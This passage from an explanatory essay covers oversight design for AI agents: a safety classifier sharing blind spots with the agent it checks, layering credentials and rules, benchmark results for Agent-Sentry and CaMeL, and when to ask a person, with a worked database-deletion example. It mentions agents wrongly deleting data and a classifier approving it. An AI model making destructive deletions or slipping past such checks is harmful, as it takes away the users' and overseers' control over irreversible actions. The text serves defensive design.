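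The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In March 2026 it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same company as the agents it was checking. If both models treat anything labeled "staging" as safe to delete, the classifier will approve the agent's mistake. This would be a common-cause failure, as when two contactors from the same bad batch both fail. Anthropic's error rates don't separate these shared mistakes from others. A limited credential is a better backup than a second classifier because its limits don't depend on how a model interprets the command.

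The classifier therefore belongs below sandboxes, credentials and fixed rules, at least for dangers that a rule can describe, but above routine confirmation prompts. It is most useful for actions that rules can't settle. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines rules and a classifier in this way and sends only 3.1% of tool calls to a language model. In its developers' tests, it blocked 94.3% of attacks and preserved 95.1% of useful work, while CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and preserved 31.0% of useful work.

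### When to ask a person

The main reason to ask a person is that an action could do damage nobody could undo, apart from decisions that depend on something only the user knows. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions into three groups:

- Reading public or openly shared data needs only an automatic check.
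- Changes within the user's own workspace need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data.
- Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as payments and emails, need stronger approval.

The last group is too broad for an agent that sends fifty emails a day, because its user would soon approve the emails by habit. The gate could require approval only for emails with new recipients or private data in attachments, and let routine replies through.

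Asking about permissions instead of individual actions also reduces the number of questions. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of the changes to Progent's rules would have needed approval. A person can approve a batch of actions at once, as long as the gate then allows exactly that batch. The agent may not need to ask at all if a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours or if a backup exists that the agent can't reach.

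The company could keep a backup of the test database and let the agent delete up to 500 unmarked records a day, provided they are more than 90 days old. Only a larger deletion would need a developer's approval, and the gate would show the developer the number of records, their ages and whether the backup had worked. If the developer approved 2,000 deletions and the agent then added another record to the list, the gate would block the changed request.
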